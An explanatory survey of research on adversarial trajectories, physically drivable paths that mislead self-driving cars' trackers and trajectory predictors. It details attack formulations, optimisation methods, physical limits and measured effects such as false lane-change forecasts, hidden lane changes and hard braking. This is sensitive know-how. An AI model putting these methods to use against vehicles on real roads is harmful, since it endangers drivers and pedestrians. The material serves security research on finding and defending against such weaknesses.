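# Adversarial trajectories: how a crafted path of motion can mislead a self-driving car about the movement of other road users

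## What is an adversarial trajectory, and how does a self-driving car judge the motion of others?

An adversarial trajectory is a physically possible path, driven or walked near a self-driving car, that makes the car misjudge how nearby road users are moving or mistake one for another. The cameras and laser scanners record real motion, but the software misinterprets it. This requires no tampering with sensors and nothing attached to objects. Security researchers compute such paths to find weak points before someone exploits them. A careless driver may also occasionally produce a similar path by accident, so these paths matter for ordinary safety too.

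A self-driving car (the victim) is travelling beside another car (the attacker), which is driving straight ahead in its own lane. The attacker speeds up, slows down and drifts slightly, staying within half a metre of the line it would otherwise have followed. The victim's software forecasts a lane change and brakes hard to make room, although the attacker never leaves its lane. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, computed a case of this kind from recorded traffic. Under the planning logic of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, the false forecast resulted in a planned deceleration of 12 m/s². That exceeds the system's own limit for normal driving and is more than ordinary tyres can usually deliver. On a motorway, a driver following behind would have very little time to react.

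### From detection to braking

A self-driving system is usually a chain of modules. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on the sensors of autonomous vehicles, lists them as perception, localization, prediction, planning and control, with tracking as part of perception. They process data about the car in the next lane as follows.

A detector, usually a neural network, searches each camera image or lidar scan for objects and returns a box for each one (lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses). In the lidar system described in *3D Multi-Object Tracking* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a box consists of a centre in three coordinates, a heading, a length, width and height, and a confidence score. The tracker matches a car's boxes from frame to frame, since nothing in a box links it to earlier ones. It gives the car a track ID, a label that keeps its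 past positions together, and estimates its velocity. The predictor uses those positions to forecast where the car will be over the next few seconds. The planner compares this forecast with the victim's own intended path and chooses a path and a speed, which the controller turns into steering, throttle and braking. In the opening scene, the two paths cross in the forecast, so the planner picks a stopping point short of the crossing.

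Meanwhile, localization estimates the victim's own position and orientation, its ego pose, from satellite navigation, motion sensors and maps. The sensors measure other road users relative to the victim, so the software needs the ego pose to place them on the map.

The chain estimates each road user's position, velocity, acceleration, identity over time and expected path, which together are called object dynamics. Later modules mostly take these estimates as given. The planner has no access to the raw images, so it cannot check whether a nearby car really looks about to change lanes. However, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* that an error in a single frame may never reach the planner, because tracking and prediction draw on several frames. An attacker who works through motion has an advantage here, since real motion is already consistent from frame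 to frame.

Some newer systems merge these modules. Ju and colleagues mention UniAD, which learns driving-oriented representations directly from sensor data, and Alpamayo, which combines vision, language and action in one model. Attacks involving motion mostly target the modular design, so results against a separate tracker or predictor may not apply to a merged system.

### How a tracker follows an object

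Most trackers in autonomous systems use tracking-by-detection, which means they find the objects in each frame separately and then link the detections over time. The alternative listed in *CDKF-Track* (2026) is a single model that detects and tracks jointly. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (Bewley, Ge and colleagues, 2016) presented SORT, a much-copied example of tracking-by-detection. SORT describes each object by its state, which consists of seven numbers: the horizontal and vertical position of its box in the image, the box's area and aspect ratio, and the rates at which the two position values and the area change.

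A Kalman filter keeps the state up to date by alternating between a prediction and a correction. In one dimension, with position $p$ and velocity $v$, the prediction is

$$\hat{x}_t = F x_{t-1}, \qquad x = \begin{bmatrix} p \\ v \end{bmatrix}, \qquad F = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & \Delta t \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix},$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between frames. Multiplied out, this means that the new position equals the old position plus velocity times time, and that the velocity stays the same. Hence the name constant-velocity model. The same matrix, doubled for two directions, appears in *S3KF* (2026), a tracker for panoramic views. The filter also carries an estimate of its own uncertainty, which grows with each prediction.

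Then a new detection $z_t$ arrives, and the filter corrects itself:

$$x_t = \hat{x}_t + K\,(z_t - H\hat{x}_t).$$

$H$ picks out the part of the state that the detector measures, here the position, so the bracket is the gap between the measured and predicted positions. The gain $K$ sets how strongly the filter corrects its prediction for that gap. The result is a weighted average of prediction and measurement, with more weight on whichever is less uncertain. SORT infers velocity from the position gaps instead of measuring it, so its velocity estimate reflects a change in speed only after its position predictions have started to be wrong.

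Sudden braking shows what this costs. Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and the sensor delivers ten frames a second. The filter places the car 1.5 m further along in each frame. Now the driver brakes at 8 m/s², close to an emergency stop. In the first frame the car falls only 4 cm short of the prediction, which is hard to tell from measurement noise. But the filter still holds nearly the old velocity, and the shortfall grows. How large it gets depends on the share $\beta$ of each gap $r$ that goes into correcting the velocity, so that the estimate changes by $\beta r/\Delta t$ per frame. To keep up with braking at rate $a$, the estimate has to fall by $a\,\Delta t$ per frame, and so the gap settles at

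$$r = \frac{a\,\Delta t^2}{\beta}.$$

The predicted position is 80 cm ahead of the real car when $\beta = 0.1$ and 16 cm ahead when $\beta = 0.5$. Engineers make $\beta$ small to smooth out noisy detections, but this lengthens the lag. If a bus hides the car during the first second of braking, the filter receives no corrections and its predicted position ends up 4 m off.

Researchers already know about these weaknesses. Bewley and colleagues called the constant-velocity model "a poor predictor of the true dynamics", and *A Survey of Manoeuvring Target Tracking Methods* (2015) warns that a filter's estimates may diverge, and the track may be lost, as soon as the target manoeuvres. The model is still used because it is fast and usually accurate enough. *Observation-Centric SORT* (2022) points out that at a high frame rate almost any motion is close to straight between two frames. Problems arise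 when irregular motion coincides with occlusion. In October 2026, *Foundation4D* still used a constant-velocity Kalman filter to build tracks from recorded driving clips, though it fed the filter measured velocities as well as positions.

A richer type of filter runs several motion models in parallel and blends their estimates, which takes more computation. In *Towards Accurate State Estimation*, Nagy, Werghi and colleagues (2025) compared such a filter with one that uses a single fixed model and with their own adaptive filter, using five detectors on KITTI, a standard set of driving recordings. Replacing either of the other filters with the adaptive one raised HOTA, a tracking score out of 100, by less than 0.4 points. The choice of motion model therefore barely affects the score in ordinary traffic, and a good score is weak evidence about how a tracker copes with someone who moves oddly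 on purpose.

### Deciding which detection belongs to which track

After the prediction step, the tracker has to match its predicted boxes with the newly detected ones, which is called association. The usual measure of fit is intersection-over-union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that don't overlap score 0. Seen from above, a 4.5 m long car whose predicted box is 80 cm too far ahead still has an IoU of 0.70. Small objects have less room for error. A 30 cm shift lowers the car's IoU to 0.88, but it lowers the IoU of a pedestrian's half-metre-wide box to 0.25.

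The tracker turns each IoU into a cost, for instance $1 - \text{IoU}$, and looks for the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost. The Hungarian algorithm, a method from 1955, finds that pairing exactly. Suppose track A costs 0.3 with detection 1 and 0.2 with detection 2, while track B costs 0.9 with detection 1 and 0.4 with detection 2. Detection 2 is the better match for A, but giving it to A leaves B with detection 1, for a total of 1.1. The other pairing totals 0.7, so the algorithm gives A its worse match. A road user's label therefore depends on everyone nearby, and someone who changes only their own position can change which detection is matched to a neighbour's track.

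As safeguards, trackers reject pairs whose overlap falls below a minimum, start a new track for a detection that matches no existing one, and delete a track that has gone unmatched for too long. In its original tests, SORT deleted a track after a single missed frame. The tracker of Weng and colleagues waits longer, so one missed detection does not end a car's track. An object that loses its track gets a new ID and an empty history when it is detected again. Some trackers also compare appearance, a technique called re-identification (ReID), which helps tell road users apart but does little when they look alike.

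### Forecasting the next few seconds

Trajectory prediction starts from the tracker's history. In the notation of *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026), a predictor receives the positions of nearby vehicles over the last $H$ time steps, together with the map, and returns positions for the next $L$ steps. The history window is short. In Argoverse 1, a common test set that *TaPD* (2026) uses, the predictor receives two seconds of history at ten frames a second and forecasts the next three seconds. Apollo 6.0 also uses two seconds of history. In the tests of Zhang, Hu and colleagues on nuScenes, a set of urban recordings with two frames a second, a predictor received four past positions and forecast twelve future ones. Maps, headings and neighbouring vehicles can add information, but much of the predictor's information about the attacker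 comes from a handful of positions that the attacker chose.

Two measures of error are standard. With $\hat{p}$ for predicted and $p$ for true positions,

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\lVert \hat{p}_{t+k}-p_{t+k}\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{p}_{t+L}-p_{t+L}\rVert.$$

Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction via Neural Fusion of Multiple EKF-Based Trajectory Candidates* (2026) reports that Trajectron++, a widely used predictor, has an ADE of 0.90 m and an FDE of 1.86 m without any attack, on nuScenes vehicles over six steps (three seconds). Zhang, Hu and colleagues forecast twelve steps with a version of the same model and measured an ADE of 2.69 m, also without an attack. Errors grow with the forecast horizon, so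 an error figure is hard to interpret unless the horizon is given.

Most modern predictors return several possible paths, and researchers often score only the one that turned out closest to the truth, according to the survey *Trajectory Prediction Meets Large Language Models* (2025). But a car's planner has to act before anyone can tell which path that is. Zhang, Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring the path the model gave the highest probability.

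For an attack, distance alone is too blunt. A forecast one metre too far ahead and a forecast one metre into the victim's lane give the same ADE, with very different consequences. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore also measured the average deviation in a chosen direction,

$$D = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}(\hat{p}_{t+k}-p_{t+k})\cdot r_{t+k},$$

where $r$ is a unit vector pointing left, right, forward or back relative to the attacker's travel. This measure reveals something that ADE hides. One predictor in their tests, GRIP++, had a normal ADE of 1.97 m on the Apolloscape recordings, yet its errors to the left and right cancelled out to about one centimetre. Ordinary errors scatter, while an attacker wants errors that lean. As a rule of thumb they took half a lane width, about 1.85 m, as the deviation likely to change the victim's behaviour. Their own braking case needed only 1.27 m to the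 left, so the threshold does not mark a safe limit.

### What the attacker knows and controls

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that a model gives a wrong output. The best-known examples are images with changes too faint for a person to notice. For trajectories, the alteration $\delta$ is a change to the attacker's positions $x$, and the attacker looks for

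$$\max_{\delta}\; E\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) \quad \text{with } x+\delta \text{ drivable and close to normal driving,}$$

where $f$ is the predictor, $y$ the path that the attacker really follows afterwards, and $E$ one of the error measures above.

Tampering with a photograph's pixels leaves its label unchanged, but a driver who crafts a trajectory also controls what happens next. Any driver can make a forecast wrong by swerving at the last moment, which would surprise a human driver just as much. The basic version of the attack by Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore changes only the history and keeps the path that was recorded afterwards. The extra error then comes from how the predictor interprets the past, which is the weakness the experiment is meant to isolate.

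How the attacker finds $\delta$ depends on their access to the model. A white-box attacker knows the model completely and can calculate which small change in position raises the error fastest. A black-box attacker, who does not know the model's internals, can use a transfer attack, which means computing a path on one model and using it against another, hoping the two share a weakness.

"Black-box" attacks assume very different levels of access to the victim's software, and the label can make a result sound more practical than it is. The black-box method of Zhang, Hu and colleagues sends candidate paths to the predictor and reads its forecasts. *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) needs only a yes-or-no answer about whether a candidate path pushed the forecast past a chosen threshold, but it may query the predictor a thousand times or more about the same moment. An attacker could do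 that with a copy of the software, but not while driving next to the victim. The black-box attacker in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) has no knowledge of the victim's tracker and relies on transfer from other trackers, or on a simple manoeuvre that tends to confuse trackers in general.

In all these cases the attacker controls only its own movement, within the physical limits of a car or a human body. It cannot change the victim's sensor data or software, or steer other road users. It can watch them, and often has to. Wang and colleagues assume the attacker sees the target's path and knows where the victim's camera is and which way it points. They also distinguish machines, which can follow a computed path precisely, from human drivers and pedestrians, who can follow it only roughly.

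### Three ways to be wrong about motion

A self-driving car under attack can locate and label every road user correctly and still mispredict how they will move. In the opening scene, the tracker follows the neighbouring car correctly, but the predictor extrapolates a lane change from that car's recent wobble.

Identity errors arise earlier, during association, when the tracker matches new detections to existing tracks. If two pedestrians pass close to each other and one changes speed at the wrong moment, the best-scoring match can give one person's track ID to the other. Wang and colleagues designed the AdvTraj attack to cause this transfer. Each detection is still accurate, but the history under that ID now combines two people's movements, so the predictor extends a path that neither person took. A pedestrian walking parallel to the road can then appear to be heading into it.

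The victim misplaces other objects when it misjudges its own position or heading (its ego pose). If its estimated heading is off by one degree, an object 50 m ahead appears almost 90 cm to the side of its true place. A constant error only shifts the object, but an error that grows by one degree per second makes a parked car at that distance seem to slide sideways at nearly 0.9 m/s. The victim's own motion also distorts its lidar scans. At 20 m/s, a car travels 2 m during a scan that lasts a tenth of a second, and the software has to correct for that movement. An outsider can corrupt the correction by faking satellite-navigation signals (GNSS spoofing). This is an attack on a sensor, so it is not an adversarial trajectory, but it damages the victim's picture of moving objects in a similar way.

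Most attacks on self-driving cars target the detector or the sensor. A computed pattern, printed on a sticker or projected onto a surface, can make a camera-based detector miss a vehicle or misread a sign, and timed laser pulses can add points to a lidar scan where no object stands. The results can resemble the opening scene. Ju and colleagues designed a fixed vehicle camouflage that looks different from different angles, so that the detected box shifts a little further in each of three frames. In tests on nuScenes recordings, the planner treated the vehicle as cutting in and braked hard in up to 87.5% of cases. In this attack the box is in the wrong place, so a second sensor that measures the vehicle's true position could expose the error. With an adversarial trajectory, however, the box is where the vehicle is, so a second sensor confirms it, and a filter for strange pixels or implausible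 laser returns finds nothing to remove.

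## How can a driven path make a car forecast the wrong future?

If the victim car measures every position correctly, the error must arise when it predicts future positions from past ones. Even the simplest predictor can make this error. A constant-velocity forecaster calculates a car's velocity from its last two positions and extends that motion in a straight line.

Suppose the forecaster receives a position every half second from a car that drives straight along its lane, except that its latest position is 0.3 m to the left. Moving 0.3 m in half a second means a sideways speed of 0.6 m/s. At that speed, the car would move another 1.8 m over the next three seconds, so the forecast ends 2.1 m to the left, more than half a lane width.

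With $y_0$ for the sideways offset of the latest position and $y_{-1}$ for the offset half a second earlier, the forecast ends at

$$y_0 + \frac{3}{0.5}\,(y_0 - y_{-1}) = 7y_0 - 6y_{-1}.$$

Shifting the latest position by one centimetre moves the forecast's endpoint by seven centimetres. The position before it has a minus sign in the formula, so the attacker can move the endpoint even further by first shifting the opposite way. If the attacker's car could swing from 0.3 m right of its line to 0.3 m left of it within half a second, the forecast's endpoint would be 3.9 m off. Positions before the last two have no effect on this forecaster's output.

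### The attack as a search problem

Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to trained predictors, using a computer to choose the shifts. Theirs was the first attack on trajectory prediction to limit how the attacker may drive. It adds a small change to each position in the history of a vehicle from recorded traffic, which also changes velocity and any other inputs derived from position. The computer searches for the changes that make the predictor's forecast worst.

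"Worst" depends on what the attacker wants, so the attack has six possible objectives: ADE, FDE, and the average deviation $D$ to the left, right, front or rear. The unit vector $r$ in the formula for $D$ follows the attacker's true path, so for the front it is

$$r^{\text{front}}_{t+k} = \frac{p_{t+k+1}-p_{t+k}}{\lVert p_{t+k+1}-p_{t+k}\rVert}.$$

Rear is the opposite direction to front, and left and right are perpendicular to both. A forecast that is 2 m too far ahead and 1 m too far left at every step scores 2 for front, −2 for rear, 1 for left and −1 for right. The attacker maximises the left score to fake a lane change to the left, or the rear score to fake braking.

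The victim makes a new forecast at every frame, and a single bad one may pass too quickly to matter. The multi-frame version of the attack therefore averages the error over $M$ successive forecasts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} E\big(\hat{Y}_m(\delta),\,Y_m\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the positions, $\hat{Y}_m$ the $m$-th forecast, $Y_m$ the path that really follows, and $E$ one of the six measures. The minus sign is needed because standard optimisation software minimises. If each forecast uses a history of $H$ positions, an attack on $M$ consecutive forecasts changes $H + M - 1$ positions. On Apolloscape, which has two frames a second and a history of six positions, an attack on a single forecast changes six positions and an attack lasting three seconds changes eleven.

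### Keeping the change within limits

Without limits, the search would make the car jump about. Zhang and colleagues calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) in each dataset, treating acceleration and jerk along the direction of travel separately from those across it. Each of these quantities must stay within $\mu \pm 3\sigma$ on an altered path, a range that covers 99.7% of normally distributed values. Each position must also be within 1 m of the recorded one. Lanes in these datasets are about 3.7 m wide and cars about 1.7 m, so a car in the middle of its lane has 1 m to spare on each side.

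Whenever a change $\delta$ breaks a limit, the attack shrinks it by the largest factor that satisfies them all:

$$\max\ \theta \quad \text{such that } x + \theta\delta \text{ respects every limit and } 0 \le \theta \le 1.$$

If the car makes the same 0.3 m shift but is back on its line half a second later, its successive positions imply a sideways jerk of 7.2 m/s³, while the limit for Apolloscape is about 3.15 m/s³. So $\theta$ is 0.44, the shift shrinks to 13 cm, and the constant-velocity forecast ends 0.92 m off instead of 2.1 m. Because $\theta$ scales the change at every position, one abrupt movement weakens the whole attack, and paths that spread the movement over several positions work better.

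Limits taken from recorded driving are looser when the recordings include more extreme motion. Zhang and colleagues' limit for acceleration along the road is 1.5 m/s² on NGSIM, a set of motorway recordings, and 2.6 m/s² on nuScenes. On Apolloscape it is 9.9 m/s², about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, reran the attack on Trajectron++ with left turns from a driving simulator. The resulting paths needed more than 30 m/s² on average, which no ordinary car can manage. This shows that the method alone cannot guarantee drivable paths. It does not prove that the 2022 paths were undrivable, because the simulator recordings included collisions, which loosened the limits. In the same tests the attack raised the ADE from 0.12 m to 3.07 m, while an attack that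 altered acceleration and steering within realistic bounds raised it to about 1 m.

Schumann and colleagues also object to comparing a forecast from an altered past with an unaltered future. A car that is drifting left at the last observed moment might be unable to follow its recorded path afterwards, so the forecast could be right and the recorded path wrong. Zhang and colleagues only partly guard against this, by including three recorded positions before and after the altered stretch when they check the physical limits.

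### Finding the change

When the attacker has full knowledge of the predictor, Zhang and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD). A gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each number that the attacker can adjust. The constant-velocity forecaster's endpoint moves 7 m for each metre of shift in the latest position and −6 m for each metre of shift in the one before, so to move the endpoint left, the attacker shifts the latest position left and the previous one right. For a neural network, the software that normally calculates gradients for the network's weights can calculate them for the input positions instead.

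The search begins with a random change. In each round, it scales the whole change down by $\theta$ to fit the limits, runs the forecasts, computes the loss and moves every position a little in the direction that makes the forecast worse. After at most 100 rounds, it returns the best change it has found. The scaling step differs from textbook PGD, which replaces a change that exceeds the limits with the nearest permitted one.

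If the attacker can only submit paths and receive forecasts, the attack uses particle swarm optimisation instead. This method keeps ten candidate changes to the path, called particles. In each round, every particle moves partly in its previous direction, partly towards the best change it has found so far, and partly towards the best that any particle has found. A hundred rounds test about a thousand candidates. On Apolloscape, this harmed the forecasts almost as much as PGD did, though with somewhat larger changes to the path. The search is easy because it covers only twelve numbers, two coordinates for each of six positions, whereas an image has many thousands of pixels.

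Li and colleagues argue that rigid limits can trap a particle swarm in mediocre solutions. Their DTP-Attack instead starts with a large random change that already misleads the predictor, then moves the altered path back towards the recorded one for as long as the predictor is still misled. In one example, the mean squared difference between the two paths fell from 9.48 to 0.29 over 2,007 queries. DTP-Attack beat the particle swarm when both had 1,000 queries per scenario, but Li and colleagues confined the swarm to the range of changes that DTP-Attack had found, which may have favoured their method.

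### What trained predictors have in common with the simple one

Trained predictors also magnify small recent movements, though the factor varies. Gibson, Babazadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars*, disturbed each input of two predictors, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, and measured how much the ADE rose. Almost all of the increase came from disturbing the most recent position and velocity.

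The main reason is a simple calculation applied to the neural network's output. In Trajectron++, the network predicts control actions, and a motion model turns them into a path that starts from the current position and velocity. An error in that starting velocity carries through the whole forecast, as it does in the constant-velocity example. AgentFormer predicts positions relative to the current one, then adds the current position back. When Gibson and colleagues left the starting state of Trajectron++ undisturbed, disturbing the rest of the history raised the error by a median of 83%, about as much as disturbing the map image. These disturbances were as large as half of each input's range, or 40 m for a position, so the experiment shows which inputs the predictors are sensitive to, but not how much a driver could change the forecast.

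The predictors that Zhang and colleagues attacked differ in how closely they resemble the constant-velocity forecaster. FQA, a recurrent network that processes positions in sequence, relies mainly on the last two. Trajectron++ also uses velocities and other quantities calculated over the whole history, so changing an early position can affect its forecast too. A trained predictor can also respond to patterns in its training data. If drivers in that data often drifted left before changing lanes, a drift can make the predictor forecast a complete lane change, where the constant-velocity forecaster would only extend a slanting line. Map information can have the opposite effect and keep the forecast in the lane.

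Removing half or all of the other vehicles from the Apolloscape scenes made no clear difference to the error under attack, even though many predictors model interactions between road users. This helps the attacker, who cannot know in advance where everyone else will be. In 75 scenes, Zhang and colleagues had the attacker forecast the other road users' movements instead of giving it their true ones. The attack on GRIP++, a predictor that combines a convolutional and a recurrent network, was still 95% as strong as with the true movements.

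### How much the forecasts changed

The main experiment tested FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++ on 100 randomly chosen scenarios from each of three datasets. Trajectron++ ran both with and without a map on nuScenes, the only dataset with a map, which makes ten combinations. White-box attacks on a single forecast raised the ADE by 167% and the FDE by 150% on average. In 62.2% of attacks, the forecast deviated by more than half a lane width.

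The averages cover very different results. The table gives the ADE in metres before and after the attack, as reported by Zhang and colleagues.

| Predictor | Apolloscape, 3 s forecast | NGSIM, 5 s forecast | nuScenes, 6 s forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | 2.37 → 5.64 | 5.44 → 7.05 | 5.28 → 7.83 |
| GRIP++ | 1.97 → 7.14 | 7.29 → 9.24 | 5.46 → 8.32 |
| Trajectron++ | 1.31 → 7.11 | 2.31 → 9.64 | 5.31 → 8.73 |
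| Trajectron++ with map | no map available | no map available | 2.69 → 6.81 |

The increase ranges from 27% for GRIP++ on NGSIM to 443% for Trajectron++ on Apolloscape. Large percentage increases come mostly from predictors that were accurate before the attack. Across all ten combinations, the mean error about doubles, from 3.9 m to 7.8 m. The 62.2% figure should also be interpreted with care, because some predictors made large errors even without an attack. GRIP++ placed cars on NGSIM 5.3 m too far back in ordinary traffic, and the attack towards the rear only increased this to 5.85 m.

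Trajectron++ had the lowest normal error on Apolloscape and NGSIM, but FQA did better on both under attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the inputs. The additional quantities that make Trajectron++ accurate all depend on positions the attacker controls, whereas FQA makes little use of the earlier part of the history. A crude predictor can be harder to mislead because it uses less of what the attacker provides. Accuracy rankings in ordinary traffic therefore give little indication of which predictor will do best under attack.

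Zhang and colleagues recommend using map data, which the attacker's driving cannot alter, but it is less clear how much protection the data gave. According to the paper's text, the map lowered the ADE of Trajectron++ by 22% in normal traffic and by 31% under attack, but the averages in its results table give reductions of 49% and 22%. By the table's figures, the map reduced the error under attack, but the attack added slightly more error with the map (4.1 m) than without it (3.4 m).

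Li and colleagues found a stronger benefit from maps. On nuScenes, their attack succeeded against Trajectron++ in 78% of cases without a map and 41% with one. They counted an attack as successful if it pushed the forecast at least 2 m sideways or 3 m lengthwise using a path within the physical limits they set. Maps can also be attacked. Gibson and colleagues sharply increased the errors of both predictors they tested by making barely visible changes to the map image. But that attack requires access to the victim's data, which a driver in the next lane does not have.

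On Apolloscape, vehicles that were accelerating or braking by more than 1 m/s² on average also had a higher ADE than others, by 31% in normal traffic and 20% under attack. Typical cases were cars turning at a junction or stopping at a line, where past movement is little help in predicting what comes next.

### Smaller and longer attacks

Zhang and colleagues also tested tighter limits on Apolloscape. The attack raised the ADE by 239% with the usual 1 m limit and by 86% with a limit of 0.2 m. The share of attacks that shifted the forecast by more than half a lane width fell from 53.6% to 27%. A driver who stays within 0.2 m of the recorded path can therefore still cause a serious error in about a quarter of cases, at least for a single forecast.

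Keeping the deception going is harder. When the attack had to mislead every forecast for three seconds, the ADE rose by 142%, and only 22% of attacks caused a deviation of more than half a lane width. The average sideways deviation fell from 2.49 m to 0.95 m.

This happens because the constant-velocity formula gives the latest position a weight of 7 and the second latest a weight of −6. Half a second later, the latest position has become the second latest, so a shift to the left that pushed one forecast to the left pushes the next one to the right. The attacker could avoid this by continuing to drift left, but would soon reach the 1 m limit. If only that limit applied, the attacker could move the endpoint of a single constant-velocity forecast by up to 13 m, but the endpoints of six successive forecasts by an average of at most 3 m. Trained predictors do not follow such an exact rule, but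 their forecasts also share most of their input from one frame to the next.

A single wrong forecast may cause only brief braking, because the planner updates its decision as new forecasts arrive.

### Attacks computed on a different predictor

Zhang and colleagues scored transfer attacks by dividing the error a path caused in the target predictor by the error it caused in the predictor they had computed it for. They then averaged this ratio over the six measures.

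| Target | Path computed on Trajectron++ | Path computed on GRIP++ | Path computed on FQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | 64.7% | 60.8% | – |
| GRIP++ | 39.5% | – | 42.8% |
| Trajectron++ | – | 15.5% | 16.5% |

About 90% of the transferred paths increased the target's error at least slightly. FQA was the easiest target, which fits its reliance on the last two positions, since almost any attack disturbs them. Trajectron++ was the hardest, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because a path computed on a predictor with fewer inputs does not disturb all the inputs Trajectron++ uses.

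The scores slightly overstate transfer because they include the target model's ordinary error. Going by the normal errors in the results table, a path crafted to mislead FQA would still score about 8% on Trajectron++ if it had no effect. The measured 16.5% is therefore a weak effect, while the scores above 60% against FQA are substantial.

### From a wrong forecast to a braking car

Zhang and colleagues examined three cases to see how such errors would affect a victim. Each case used GRIP++, an Apolloscape scene and a three-second attack. The first is the false lane change that led to planned braking of 12 m/s². Before the attack, the forecast for the neighbouring car deviated by only 0.18 m on average. Under attack, the forecast crossed the victim's path during the first three frames.

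The researchers then reproduced a false lane change in simulation with the complete Baidu Apollo 6.0 system, which used a different neural predictor and ten positions a second instead of two. According to *Prediction-ADV*, the attack's project page, the simulated car braked hard. The weakness is therefore not limited to GRIP++ or to sparse sampling, but a single demonstration cannot show how often the attack would work.

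Hiding a real manoeuvre could be more dangerous than faking one. In one case, the attacker moved into the victim's lane along a path crafted to make the forecasts show it continuing straight ahead, and the victim detected the lane change 2.5 seconds late. The defences that Zhang and colleagues tried did not help in this case because the path was smooth.

In the third case the attacker drove about 10 m in front of the victim and varied its speed slightly. The forecasts fell short by 2.99 m on average, compared with 0.22 m before, as if the attacker were about to brake. In one frame the predicted path was half its original length, and the planning logic slowed the victim down.

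### Results on newer predictors

Zhang and colleagues' figures describe predictors that were current in 2022, but later researchers have often tested the same ones. Li and colleagues (2026) used GRIP++ and Trajectron++, and their attacks succeeded in 41% to 81% of cases. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) also includes Trajectron++, along with the more recent ADAPT.

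The original attack works better on some predictors than on others. *EL-Attack* (Bai, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested it on two more, VectorNet and TNT. It succeeded in 49.6% of tests on VectorNet but 11.6% on TNT, which first selects likely destinations and then fits paths to them. Many of the crafted paths also broke the rules for physically possible driving, including 62.4% of those against VectorNet. The new attack proposed in the paper produced no paths that broke these rules and succeeded in more than 87% of tests on both predictors. Against Traj-LLM, which incorporates a large language model, the new attack succeeded in 41.6% of tests and raised the ADE from 1.88 m to 3.11 m.

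*STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) compared newer predictors on recordings from German roundabouts. Its attacks altered acceleration and steering instead of positions, and it also limited how far the attacker's later path could change. It scored only the best of six predicted paths, which is lenient towards the predictors. When the predictors were trained on the roundabout data and attacks were limited to 1 m, ADAPT's error rose from 1.74 m to 2.32 m, AutoBot's from 1.65 m to 14.5 m, and Wayformer's from 1.36 m to 10.2 m. Wayformer had been among the most accurate predictors in the tests without attacks, so here too high accuracy did not guarantee robustness.

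ADAPT's error grew with the permitted change, and paths computed on other predictors had little effect on it, as one would expect from an attack. But the errors of AutoBot and Wayformer were almost the same whether the limit was 0.25 m or 1 m, and no matter which predictor the path had been computed on. Schumann and colleagues conclude that an attacker may not need to know the victim's predictor. The errors could also be this uniform because both predictors were reacting to something that all the altered paths shared, such as the smoothing applied to them. Running the predictors on paths with the same smoothing but no attack would show how much of the increase in error comes from the attack.

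## How do researchers keep a crafted path drivable and close to normal driving?

An attack that shifts recorded positions freely can produce motion that no car could perform. Suppose a car drives straight at a steady speed, and the attack moves one recorded position 20 cm to the left. If positions are half a second apart, as in nuScenes, the car would need to accelerate sideways at up to 1.6 m/s² to pass through that point and return to its line by the next one, which any car can do. If they are a tenth of a second apart, as in Apollo, it would need 40 m/s², about four times what tyres can deliver.

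Even a drivable altered path may rule out what the car did next in the recording, such as turning left at a junction. A forecast can then be counted as wrong even if it fits the altered path, so Schumann and colleagues object to comparing forecasts with the unaltered future.

A "realistic" path can mean one that a car could drive, one that stays near the recorded path, or one in which the driver is still carrying out the same manoeuvre. A path can meet one of these requirements and fail another. With ten positions a second, a path that switches between 5 cm left and 5 cm right of the recorded one at each position stays very close to it, but needs 20 m/s² of sideways acceleration, which is too much for an ordinary car. A smooth lane change is easy to drive, but it is a different manoeuvre from staying in lane.

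### Changing the controls instead of the positions

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, avoid impossible motion by changing how the attacker accelerates and steers, then calculating the path that results. They describe the car by its position $(x, y)$, heading $\theta$ and speed $v$. The controls are the acceleration $a$ and the curvature $\kappa$, which is one divided by the radius of the turn. A curvature of 0.2 per metre means a circle with a 5 m radius, about the tightest an ordinary car can drive. In a time step of length $\Delta t$, the car's speed, heading and position change by

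$$\Delta v = a\,\Delta t, \qquad \Delta\theta = \kappa v\,\Delta t, \qquad (\Delta x,\ \Delta y) = v\,\Delta t\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta).$$

This is a kinematic bicycle model, so called because it treats the two wheels on each axle as one. Whatever controls the attack uses, the car can only move forwards along its heading and turn gradually, so it cannot jump sideways.

The recordings contain positions but no controls, so the attack has to work backwards. The distance between two positions gives the speed, the change in speed gives the acceleration, and the change in heading per metre travelled gives the curvature. The half-second gaps on nuScenes are too long for accurate estimates. Cao and colleagues therefore first reconstruct a denser path. They start with straight lines between the recorded positions and adjust the controls $u$ to solve

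$$\min_u\; \text{MSE}\big(D(u), X\big) + \ell_{\text{dyn}}(u),$$

where $D(u)$ is the dense path that the controls produce and $X$ the recorded positions. The mean squared error (MSE) keeps the path on the recorded points, and $\ell_{\text{dyn}}$ penalises motion outside the range of a real vehicle.

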